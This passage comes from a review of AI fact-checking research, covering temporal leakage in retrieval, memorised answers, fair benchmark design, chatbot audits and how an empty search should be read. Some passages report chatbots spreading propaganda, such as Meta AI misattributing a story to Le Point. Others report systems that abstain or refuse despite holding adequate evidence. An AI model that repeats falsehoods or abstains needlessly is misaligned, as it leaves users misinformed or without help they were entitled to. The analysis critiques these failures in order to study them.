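El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited search engines' date filters using 393 questions from Metaculus, a site where people predict future events. The outcomes were already known. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 searches restricted to pages from before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about what happened later. Its ratings exactly matched human ratings for 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were by one grade.

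With Google's filter, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major later information, and 41% had a page that directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Each question had about a hundred chances to produce a leak, and only about a third of the pages contained any later information, so a system that reads only the top few results would encounter fewer leaks.

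El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets in:

- Someone updates an old page. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- A box of related articles shows current news. A 2016 article about North Korea carried a link to a report of a missile launch in December 2023.
- The page gives a wrong date. One page that was supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
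- Something is missing that should be there. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggests that there hadn't been one.

The first three could also defeat Lu and Setiawan's dating method, because a correct publication date doesn't show when somebody added a particular sentence.

El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how leaked information affects forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions, a model scored 0.244 without any documents, 0.242 with documents free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it away. They chose only questions for which at least one page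 revealed the answer, so these scores don't show the average effect of leakage across all questions.

The percentages may not apply to fact-checking. A forecasting question asks about an event that the press is likely to report, whereas a false rumour may attract no later coverage apart from a fact-check. But pages leak in the same ways whatever the kind of question, and they leaked more often when the cutoff was older. About 46% of Google's pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for those from 2025. AVeriTeC's claims are mostly from 2020 or earlier, so anyone who runs new date-filtered searches for them should expect many of the pages to contain later information.

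### Answers the model already remembers

The outcome may also be in a language model's training data, and removing late documents from the evidence doesn't change that. To test for this, Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B whether each of 2,554 claims was true without giving it any evidence, then repeated the test with placeholders for people, places, organisations and dates. In "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19", placeholders replaced both the country and the disease, which the software had mistaken for a person. The model's probability that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

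Over the whole set, recall on true claims fell from 0.42 to 0.13. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because about two-thirds of the claims were false and the model labeled more of those correctly. Lu and Setiawan conclude that the names had been triggering the model's memory of what happened.

Hiding the names could lower recall simply because it removes information needed to check a claim, such as which country developed a vaccine and against which disease. Lu and Setiawan therefore ran the test on GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training text ended in 2017, before nearly all of the claims. Its recall on true claims rose from 0.39 to 0.69 when they hid the names, so lost information alone did not produce the same collapse. A second modern model, phi-4, behaved like Qwen. In both modern models, hiding names also lowered confidence about three times as much for true claims as for false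 ones, which a general drift towards "false" would not explain.

This is decent evidence that the modern models use stored knowledge about the names, but weaker evidence that they remember the outcomes. GPT-2-XL is a much poorer model that was only 60.6% accurate before the masking, so it may have had little ability to lose. A better model with no memory of 2020 could still use names to judge what is plausible, as a person would. The test cannot separate that background knowledge from a memory of the verdict.

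Another test uses claims that appeared after the model's training. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that adds 1,000 claims every quarter. It measures error as the squared difference between the model's score and the correct score, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without web search, the tested models' average error rose from about 0.6 to above 0.8 on claims later than their training data. Always answering "not enough information" would have done only a little worse. The pattern was the same for text claims alone, so the growing share of videos doesn't explain it.

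Even a new claim may be answerable from old knowledge. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-check of each from memory. It flagged a claim if the evidence in the model's article closely matched the evidence in the professional fact-check, which happened for 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model. One flagged claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Older facts rule out the candidacy, since he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

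He and colleagues found that when the models had web search, macro-F1 was 2 to 11 points higher on the flagged claims than on the others. They call this inflation from contamination, but claims about well-documented facts may also be easier to research. A human fact-checker would also use Barron Trump's date of birth. It is global counter-evidence that existed before the claim, so recalling it is a legitimate way to reach the verdict. The score is misleading only if someone uses it to predict performance on claims that no earlier fact can settle.

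### A fair test

A fair test starts with the date of the claim and the date of the verdict. According to Lu and Setiawan, Facebook removed posts saying COVID-19 was man-made until May 2021, when it began to allow them because the idea of a laboratory leak was getting serious attention. A benchmark that includes this claim has to specify what point in time the right answer reflects. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the system a reference time for each claim and label the claim as of that time. None of the 14 other datasets they compared does this. The cutoff for evidence should be the date of the claim. *RW-Post* (2026) excludes sources from the date of the fact-check onwards, which still admits anything published between the claim and the fact-check.

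The next step is to replace date-filtered live search with saved, time-stamped copies of web pages, which El Lahib and colleagues recommend but did not test. The tester can save pages for a new claim on the day it appears, but for an old claim only copies that an archive made before the claim are safe, and many pages will have none. A live search engine should not rank the saved pages, because its order reflects what people find relevant today. Where saved copies are impractical, the tester can check each search result for facts from after the cutoff date. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, does this, but 1.37% of a sample of 10,000 results that had passed its filter still stated such a fact.

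The next step is to remove fact-checks of the claim and pages that repeat them. Blocking a list of domains removes the fact-checks but not pages that repeat them, such as the Pinterest page about Merle Haggard. For those pages, *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) offers a classifier, trained on 91,632 articles, that labels text as credible, unreliable or leaked. Removing every page that contains words such as "fake" would go too far, because it would also remove the notices on satire sites, which fact-checkers look for. Fact-checks published before the claim belong in a separate test of claim matching.

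Testers can check whether a system relies on memory by running it without search on claims from before and after its training data ends, then comparing the scores. The two sets should have a similar mix of topics and verdicts, or the difference in scores may have another cause. Comparing scores with and without the names in the claims hidden gives a second indication of memory. If the developer hasn't published when the training data ended, only claims made after the model's release are safe to use as the later set.

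Finally, testers should compare every score with a claim-only baseline, which is the same model's score without evidence, and with the score for always choosing the most common verdict. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o without evidence was 53.2% accurate on AVeriTeC's development set, where answering "refuted" every time would get 61%. In Lu and Setiawan's experiment, Qwen3-14B was right 75.3% of the time without evidence, so the point-in-time evidence added only 2.9 points. More than half of the claims had no such evidence, so this gain understates how much it can help. Testers should therefore report the claim-only score separately for claims with and without point-in-time evidence.

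## How well current systems check new claims

The systems that Glockner and colleagues criticised in 2022 mostly worked from a single sentence without context. A current system may open the original post and search the live web several times. It can reach a correct verdict by repeating an existing fact-check (claim matching), by finding direct evidence, or by tracing the claim to its source and judging that source, as Nguyen did with the sharks. A system that depends on claim matching will fail on new claims even if it scores well on old ones.

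A fact-checking system's answer often doesn't show how the system reached it. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows a system checking a claim that Sean Connery had refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. The system answered that the letter came from Scoopertino, a website that publishes invented news about Apple. It took this explanation from a web page about the hoax, so a person had already traced the source, although the answer makes it look as if the system did.

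### Matching a claim to an existing fact-check

Claim matching is itself hard, because people rarely repeat a claim word for word. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems had to match social media posts to a database of fact-checked claims. One German post argued that the "occupier statute" would lapse if fewer than half of voters turned out. The matching claim was "Germany is an occupied country". In the track where a post and its match could be in different languages, systems had to search about 272,000 claims. Their score was the share of posts with at least one correct match in the top ten results.

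Peng and colleagues collected the posts from links in fact-checking articles and from warning labels on Facebook and Instagram, so every post had a matching fact-check. The competition therefore measures how well a system finds an existing fact-check, but not whether it can detect that none exists, which matters more for a new claim.

The same limitation affects a much larger test of language models. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "not enough information". Some could search the web. In a condition called curated context, a program also gave each model the most similar summaries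 from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. These are the macro-F1 scores for some of the models:

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because a model gets no credit for calling a "Mostly False" claim "False". Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did only slightly better than ordinary ones, and not consistently. We would expect this if the models mainly lacked facts.

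The second column measures claim matching. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of claims. A model only had to recognise the matching summary and copy its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The experiment supports the conclusion about access, but it can't show that the models reason well about evidence, because they didn't need to.

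Much of the gain from web search probably also came from claim matching. In 46% of its answers, and 72% of those with any link, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article whose rating it was supposed to predict. Its most cited sources also included other fact-checking sites, news outlets and government websites. Gemini rarely gave links, and its score fell slightly when it could search.

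DeVerna and colleagues say they did not test breaking news. The closest cases in their data are the roughly 3% in which the program failed to retrieve the matching summary, and the models were poor at recognising when to abstain. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones have replaced them. A newer model might well score higher on the same claims, but if it improved by finding the PolitiFact article more often, the improvement would not carry over to new claims.

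### Claims less than a day old

Arya and colleagues tested their system, RealTiCheck, on 174 claims less than 24 hours old, so recent that fact-checkers had rarely had time to publish anything about them. They hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check the claims and compared the system's verdicts with theirs. The fact-checkers used the evidence available at the time, so the correct answers did not depend on later evidence.

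RealTiCheck searches the web for news related to a claim and uses language models to judge whether the articles support it. If the share of supporting evidence meets a threshold set by the operator, the verdict is "supports". Otherwise it is "does not support". On benchmark datasets, Arya and colleagues found that limiting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, limiting it to relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%.

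This design avoids the problem of missing counter-evidence, because the system can withhold support without finding a contradiction. If a rumour has no basis and no news organisation has repeated it, the search finds no support and the system gives the right answer. But the verdict is vaguer, because "does not support" covers both claims that the evidence refutes and claims that nobody has reported on, including true ones that reporters haven't got to yet.

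RealTiCheck's F1 for the "supports" label was 0.83 with the required share set at 25%, and 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers all agreed. Raising the share to 75% gave a precision of 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with the system on about one in eight of the claims it called supported.

These headline figures all concern supported claims, and nobody can work out from them how many unsupported claims the system caught. F1 for one label ignores the claims that the system correctly left out of it. A program that answered "supports" every time would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of claims that are supported, p. Its F1 would be:

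F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If 71% of the claims were supported, a program that labeled every claim as supported would match RealTiCheck's score of 0.83 without checking anything. If only 40% were, that program would score 0.57, and RealTiCheck's result would be much more impressive. A fact-checker would need to know RealTiCheck's recall on unsupported claims to judge how useful it is against misinformation.

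RealTiCheck can also mistake articles that repeat a false claim for evidence that supports it. Neither filter would have removed the Daily Telegraph and Euronews articles that repeated the shark claim, since both outlets are mainstream and the articles were relevant. Systems like this can handle rumours that the press ignores, but not ones it has repeated without checking.

Even so, the study is the best evidence here that software can help check a claim on the day it appears. The fact-checkers worked independently of the system, and claim matching could have helped only with claims that repeated older ones. Most of the correct "supports" verdicts must have come from news reports of what was claimed. Finding support for true claims lets fact-checkers spend their time on the rest.

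### A right verdict with adequate evidence

The 2025 AVeriTeC competition gave no credit for a right verdict unless the system also produced adequate evidence. A language model broke the human annotators' evidence into single facts and measured how many the system's evidence covered. For example, if there were four facts and the system had to cover more than half, the threshold Yoon and colleagues used in their own tests, a system with the right verdict would get credit if it covered three facts but not if it covered only one.

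The winning system, described by Ullrich, scored 0.33 on 1,000 previously unseen claims. Yoon and colleagues came second with 0.27, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.20.

The winner may have judged more than a third of the claims correctly, because a right verdict earned no credit without adequate evidence. The organisers also calculated an older score, which required the right verdict too but compared the evidence mainly by its wording. The baseline got 0.50 on that score but only 0.20 on the new one, so at least half of its verdicts were right and much of the credit it lost was for evidence. The winner got 0.41 on the older score, which was lower than the baseline.

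The evidence requirement is useful because it penalises a system that guesses "refuted" and happens to be right. But there is often more than one way to refute a claim. A system that proves a rumour impossible could lose credit if the annotators had refuted it by tracing it to a satire site, even though the system's evidence was just as good.

The organisers also limited entrants to openly available models, a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory and an average of one minute per claim. The systems searched a supplied collection of web documents rather than the live web. The winner used Qwen3-14B, a small model even in 2025. The score of 0.33 is therefore a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

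A larger model might not have helped much at the time, however. When Ullrich replaced Qwen3-14B with a 2024 version of GPT-4o and kept the retrieved documents the same, the score on the development set fell from 0.42 to 0.40. The choice of documents seems to have mattered more. Yoon and colleagues asked a language model to write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, then retrieved the documents most similar to it. This method probably works best when the collection contains a real article of that kind.

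Systems with live search have higher reported scores. *ClaimCheck* reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC with an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, by planning its searches, summarising what it found and searching again when necessary. That figure measures only the accuracy of the verdicts, so it isn't comparable with the winner's 0.33. Searching live for claims several years old also risks returning leaked evidence.

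Search can also make a system less accurate. Usmanova and colleagues tested the same models on the same claims with and without retrieved evidence. The evidence raised Llama 3.1-70B's accuracy from 64.0% to 70.8% on AVeriTeC but lowered it from 53.9% to 34.5% on ClimateCheck. ClimateCheck's informal posts share few words with the scientific abstracts that the system searches, so presumably many of the results were irrelevant and misled the model.

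A much simpler classifier that read no evidence did better on ClimateCheck than every system that used evidence. It had learned from labelled examples which words tend to go with which verdict, and it was right 60% of the time. The two systems from the 2025 competition scored 37% and 40%. Because the classifier had not checked anything, its score is a reason to doubt the benchmark and does not justify using the classifier.

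Usmanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with a leading closed model, stronger than Llama 3.1 (2024), and it too did worse with the retrieved evidence than without it. They also tested an agent that could search several times, which did better on AVeriTeC than a single search but far worse than models given evidence chosen by people. New claims may cause similar problems, because searching for one often returns pages on the same topic that don't address it.

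### Reports from everyday use

Benchmarks limit what a system can use, and people who use these tools for real work have reached very different conclusions about how well the tools perform. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found chatbots giving out misinformation about wars, AI-generated images and royal quarrels. NPR, the American public broadcaster, tested chatbots with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The resulting article, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), is more positive than its authors expected.

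| Report | Systems | Material | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caulfield, November 2026 | One purpose-built agent, model not named | 82 new photos from X | The agent's developer | "Brilliant" checks, no error rate |
| NPR, tested in July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, versions not named | 30 questions about 15 false narratives | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | About three-quarters debunked |
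| Full Fact, August 2026 | Several chatbots | Fake content and false claims circulating online | Full Fact | Misinformation both before and after it published its checks |

NPR's questions were about narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the narrative at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results failed more often.

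This is a good result, but every narrative in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied whatever it was asked about would have got a perfect score. The 180 answers also cover only 15 stories, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could change the result considerably.

NPR did not distinguish between the ways the chatbots reached their answers. Some of the narratives were months old, which left time for fact-checks to appear, and news organisations had presumably reported the shelling of the monastery. But ChatGPT appears to have traced the source of one claim. When asked how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, it answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data. That is a reason to distrust the figure even if nobody has published the correct one.

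Other chatbots got the source wrong. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim and cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of fake news sites. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point. Le Point never published the story, which came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

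The conditions that Glockner and colleagues described still seem to cause errors. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers also found that models may do much better on such questions once their training data includes fact-checks. The model is then matching the claim from memory, which still depends on someone having checked it first.

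Web access has not steadily improved how chatbots handle false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that the rate at which chatbots spread false information had doubled in a year. During that year, developers had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Declining can also count as a failure in these audits, although a refusal leaves the user uninformed and doesn't spread the claim. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer.

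Full Fact's comparison of chatbot answers before and after it published a fact-check comes closest to separating claim matching from the other methods. Before publication, a chatbot could not have copied the charity's check, though another organisation might have covered the same claim. Afterwards, the chatbot only needed to find the article. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages, so publishing a fact-check does not ensure that a chatbot will use it. The comparison does not show how common either kind of failure is.

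Chatbots do better on subjects with plenty of official information, although they still make mistakes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. None of the models repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated rules as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, even though the right evidence existed.

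Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, built an agent that receives a whole post, including its image. It checked the 82 photos overnight without supervision. Many of its checks relied on claim matching. Some of the photos were variations on older fakes, and some had been debunked ten years earlier. Caulfield considers this normal, since much human fact-checking also reuses old work. In one case Caulfield described to NPR, the only existing debunk of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it.

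Other checks did not depend on an earlier fact-check. One post showed the wrestler John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent found the original photograph, which an Australian news site had published in 2023. It showed Cena on a film set in a black T-shirt and checked miniskirt. The paper in Cena's hand, a white car and the pattern on a wall matched in both pictures, so the agent could avoid the circularity argument in the same way Atienza had by hand with the Dutch protest video.

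Another post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would not reach North American shops until June 2005. Both facts are global counter-evidence and were public long before anyone made the picture.

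These examples show that an agent can refute a new claim before any fact-checker has written about it. They don't show how often it can do so, because Caulfield doesn't report an error rate or how many checks relied on each method. Caulfield also built the agent, picked the examples and judged the results, and says the agent's work still needs human validation. In a fair comparison, independent fact-checkers would grade all 82 checks and note which piece of evidence decided each one.

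The age of the models may explain part of the disagreement between these reports. Caulfield's test is the most recent, and developers have released stronger models since NPR ran its test in July. But Caulfield's agent also had a different task. It had hours to work, instructions its developer had tuned on a couple of hundred examples, and photos full of details to search for. A chatbot answering a single question has much less to work with.

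The Xbox example also suggests that counter-evidence may exist even when human fact-checkers do not find it. Glockner and colleagues counted the methods that human fact-checkers had used, and few people would think to look up the release date of a game in the background of a picture. An agent that examines every detail may find global counter-evidence for claims that a person would refute by tracing the source, or would give up on. This advantage is smaller for a single sentence such as the shark claim, which has far fewer details to check.

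## Deciding what an empty search means

A search for evidence about a new claim often finds nothing that supports or contradicts it. The system can then answer "not enough information" (NEI), or it can reject the claim because no evidence supports it. Professional fact-checkers sometimes reject claims for this reason, as they did with five of the 75 claims that Glockner and colleagues studied. Developers often design their systems not to do this.

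For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write more than a million encyclopedia articles from parametric knowledge and had another model check claims from the articles against Wikipedia and other trusted sites. Their prompt allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If a claim dates a school's founding to 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the verdict is "refuted". If the evidence covers only where the school is and what it teaches, the verdict is "insufficient", their term for NEI. The checking model sometimes broke this rule, so a program searched its explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed those verdicts from "refuted" to "insufficient". This changed 2.3% of refutations.

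For articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker refuted 1.2% of claims and found insufficient evidence for another 30.5%. Counting both as errors would have raised the apparent error rate to almost 32%. Requiring contrary evidence before refuting a claim suits this test because Saeed and Razniewski searched only for each article's subject, never for the individual claim. An encyclopedia entry on a school leaves out most of what is true about it, so the absence of a detail about the curriculum is very weak evidence that the detail is false.

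The prompt in *OpenFC* (2026) also assigns NEI (not enough information) when the system can't find reliable evidence, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) covers tools that label such claims "unsupported". In an audit of one of these tools, human annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. They thought the evidence did support the claim in the other 35%, so a search can look empty because the tool failed to recognise support it had found.

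NEI labels assigned by people also depend on the search. If one annotator answered NEI and another found a source that settled the claim, Niwa and colleagues kept the sourced verdict. That is sensible, but it means a claim labelled NEI is one that its annotators didn't settle, though another annotator might have.

### When silence counts

Silence counts against a claim if the search would probably have found support had the claim been true. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search, d the chance of finding support if it is true, and f the chance of finding apparent support if it is false. Then:

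P(true | none found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that the claim is true and the search misses the support. The denominator adds the chance that the claim is false and the search finds nothing that seems to support it. With p = 0.3, f = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the result is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 0.05. If d is only 0.2, the result is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.63), or about 0.28. The table gives results for other values of d and for a more plausible claim, with f still at 0.1.

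| Chance of finding support if true (d) | Probability after silence, p = 0.3 | Probability after silence, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The rumour about Obama and the federal court, which Atienza rejected partly because nobody had reported such a ruling, belongs near the top of the table.

Suppose a rumour started an hour ago that a burst pipe has closed a school in a small town. The local paper may not have heard yet, and may never write about it. With d at 0.2, an empty search lowers the probability only from 0.30 to 0.28, so NEI is the right answer. By the next day d might be 0.7, and another empty search would leave the probability at about 0.13. A verdict based on an empty search therefore needs to include the date and time of the search.

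The formula accounts for finding no support, but an empty search also finds no contradiction. Let c be the chance of finding a contradiction if the claim is false. If a search for a false claim never finds both support and contradiction, 1 − f becomes 1 − f − c. For a famous old rumour, c might be 0.6, because somebody would probably have debunked it by now if it were false. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, an empty search raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.30 to 0.53. For a new claim that nobody has had time to debunk, c is close to zero and the simpler formula works.

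### Why d is hard to estimate

The value of d depends on whether anyone would have published a record of the event and whether the system would find and recognise it. Developers can test retrieval on claims whose evidence they already have. The chance of publication is much harder to estimate, because that requires a sample of true claims that includes unreported ones. Benchmarks can't provide this sample, since a claim is labelled true only if somebody confirmed it. They are also a poor record of what evidence was available in time, as Lu and Setiawan found when they tried to date the evidence in AVeriTeC.

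The chance of publication also varies with the place, the language and the kind of event. A claim can include a reason for its own lack of coverage, such as a cover-up. That lowers d, so finding no coverage is weaker evidence against the claim. But a cover-up that has fooled every reporter is unlikely to begin with, so p should also be low.

The easiest case is a complete record, where d is practically 1. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise this case. In one question, the model sees a list of paper titles, none containing "calibrated retrieval", and has to say whether any paper at the conference had that phrase in its title. The correct answer is no if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search or a complete index of the main track only.

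One study tested three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 2,500 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair had the same facts and differed only in whether the evidence covered everything asked about. Without special instructions, the models answered "no" to between 37% and 76% of the questions whose answer was unknown. Adding a rule to choose "unknown" when in doubt reduced wrong "no" answers but increased wrong "unknown" answers. For Qwen, the former fell from 27% to 13%, while the latter rose from 13% to 31%.

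The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was incomplete. They recognised this at most 28% of the time under the main prompts, and in most tests Gemma never did. A fact-checking system is nearly always in this position, because web search results don't come with a statement of what they leave out. The models tended to reject too much here, which is the error that Saeed and Razniewski's rule is meant to prevent.

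### What models learn from NEI examples

Developers can also train a model to recognise insufficient evidence, but the result depends on how they make the "not enough information" (NEI) examples, as Thorne and colleagues found with FEVER. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, May 2026) studied this systematically, mainly with scientific claims from SciFact.

Qiu and colleagues built "not enough information" (NEI) examples in five ways. The easy kinds paired the claim with a fixed placeholder meaning "no evidence", an unrelated passage, or sentences picked from predictable positions. The hard kinds paired it with a passage that shared many of its words but didn't settle it, or with sentences from a cited abstract other than the relevant ones. Only the NEI evidence changed between versions, so differences in the results came from how they had built it.

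Three classifiers trained on placeholders recognised placeholders perfectly and never once answered NEI on the hard kinds. This happened in all 15 training runs. Two annotators had confirmed that the evidence in a separate set of 54 hard examples really was insufficient, and one of the classifiers, DeBERTa, gave these results on it:

| NEI examples used in training | Hard examples correctly labelled NEI |
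|---|---|
| Placeholders | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 22% |
| Both hard kinds | 77% |
| All five kinds | 92% |

The classifiers trained on easy examples mostly answered "supported" instead, with high confidence. They had learned to detect a missing or off-topic passage, so they treated any on-topic passage as support. In the formula, such a classifier has a very high f. This is dangerous for new claims because a live search almost always returns something on topic, such as articles about vaccines, sharks, or both.

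Larger models can lose this ability too. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, recognised 96% of the 54 hard examples without extra training, partly because it overused the NEI label. After training on placeholders, it recognised 1%. After training on all five kinds, it recognised 86% and no longer overused the label. The set is small and covers only scientific claims, but effects of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Qiu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark state how its NEI examples were made and report a separate score for each kind.

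### Abstaining with the evidence in hand

A system can give an NEI verdict even when its search isn't empty. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues separated errors of retrieval, search control (deciding what to search for and when to stop) and judgement. They followed the annotators' evidence through a system and recorded where it was lost, using 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The judge, which read up to eight passages and gave the verdict, was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

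Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with methods that plan questions, search repeatedly, or let the model choose its own tools. They ran each claim through the system twice. In the easy condition, the system searched only evidence that the annotators had chosen. In the full condition, it searched all of Wikipedia or, for the AVeriTeC claims, thousands of archived web pages.

The full condition suggests how low d can be even when a record exists. A single search returned the complete evidence for 109 of 128 Wikipedia claims, or 85%. Among 39 AVeriTeC claims whose cited pages were all in the collection, it returned all of those pages for only six, or 15%. A system may not need every cited page, so 15% is too low an estimate of d. But if d were that low, an empty search would lower a probability of 0.30 only to 0.29, even for an event the press was certain to report. Repeated searching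 barely helped. The most active method used eight to eleven model calls per claim and returned complete evidence less often than the single search.

In the easy condition, the single search found nearly all the evidence, yet 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted still ended as NEI. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these and reached a verdict on the other 18, but validation rules then changed those verdicts to NEI.

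These rules are meant to stop the system from asserting what it can't back up. One requires at least one passage that the judge has marked as supporting or refuting the claim, in line with the verdict. Another applies to claims about what somebody said and requires a second check of whether the evidence establishes the speaker, the statement and its date. Of the 24 verdicts the rules changed, ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine went from one wrong answer to another. On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than a program that always answers "refuted" would get.

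The rule about statements caused most of the harm, blocking ten verdicts, seven of which were right. It applies when a claim contains a word from a list of reporting verbs. One such claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date. The judge had correctly refuted it using a page that reported no confirmed cases on that date, but the rule changed the verdict to NEI. The rule also applied to the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", because the program treated "states" as a verb.

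In five other cases, the judge's output was contradictory. For the claim that Labor Day is "incapable" of honouring what workers have contributed, the conclusion in the judge's reasoning was that the claim was refuted, but the verdict field contained "supported". The validation rule detected the mismatch but could only return NEI (not enough information). Taking the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the right answer in all five cases.

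Pavlíček and colleagues then gave the same passages to ten judge models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Of 215 claims with a definite label, the models left between 17 and 82 as NEI, and the 9-billion-parameter model left the fewest. Validation caused only 85 of the 476 abstentions, and the models made the rest themselves. For seven of the ten models, the validation rules removed more correct verdicts than they added. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages were sufficient, so some of the abstentions may have been justified. All ten models are also much weaker than the best ones now available.

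In some of its 15 abstentions, the original judge applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. It did not treat a film's being described as science fiction as proof that the film was not horror, which is at least arguable. Four of its eight abstentions on AVeriTeC concerned where a claim came from. The evidence showed that the claim had started on a satirical or fake news site, and the judge abstained because this was not evidence about the event itself. Pavlíček and colleagues call such a system "cautious in a way a human fact-checker would not be".

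An invented source doesn't prove a claim false, but once a checker knows that somebody made the story up, the story's existence is no longer a reason to believe it. The claim is then only as likely as any other invented event of that kind, which for most satire is very unlikely. A system that ignores evidence of invention gives up a method that fact-checkers regularly use. Four cases are too few to show how common the problem is, and nobody independently checked the AI-assisted grouping by reason.

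The same system also abstained too little. In the easy condition, the collection had nothing on the subject of 39 Wikipedia claims labelled NEI, and the system got only one of them wrong. The collection had related sentences for another 26, and the system got 15 of those wrong. With all of Wikipedia available, it got 51 of the 65 wrong, mostly by giving a definite verdict. Pages the annotators hadn't seen may have justified some of those verdicts. Still, the results fit those of Qiu and colleagues, whose models also recognised missing evidence far more easily than insufficient evidence.

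### The cost of each mistake

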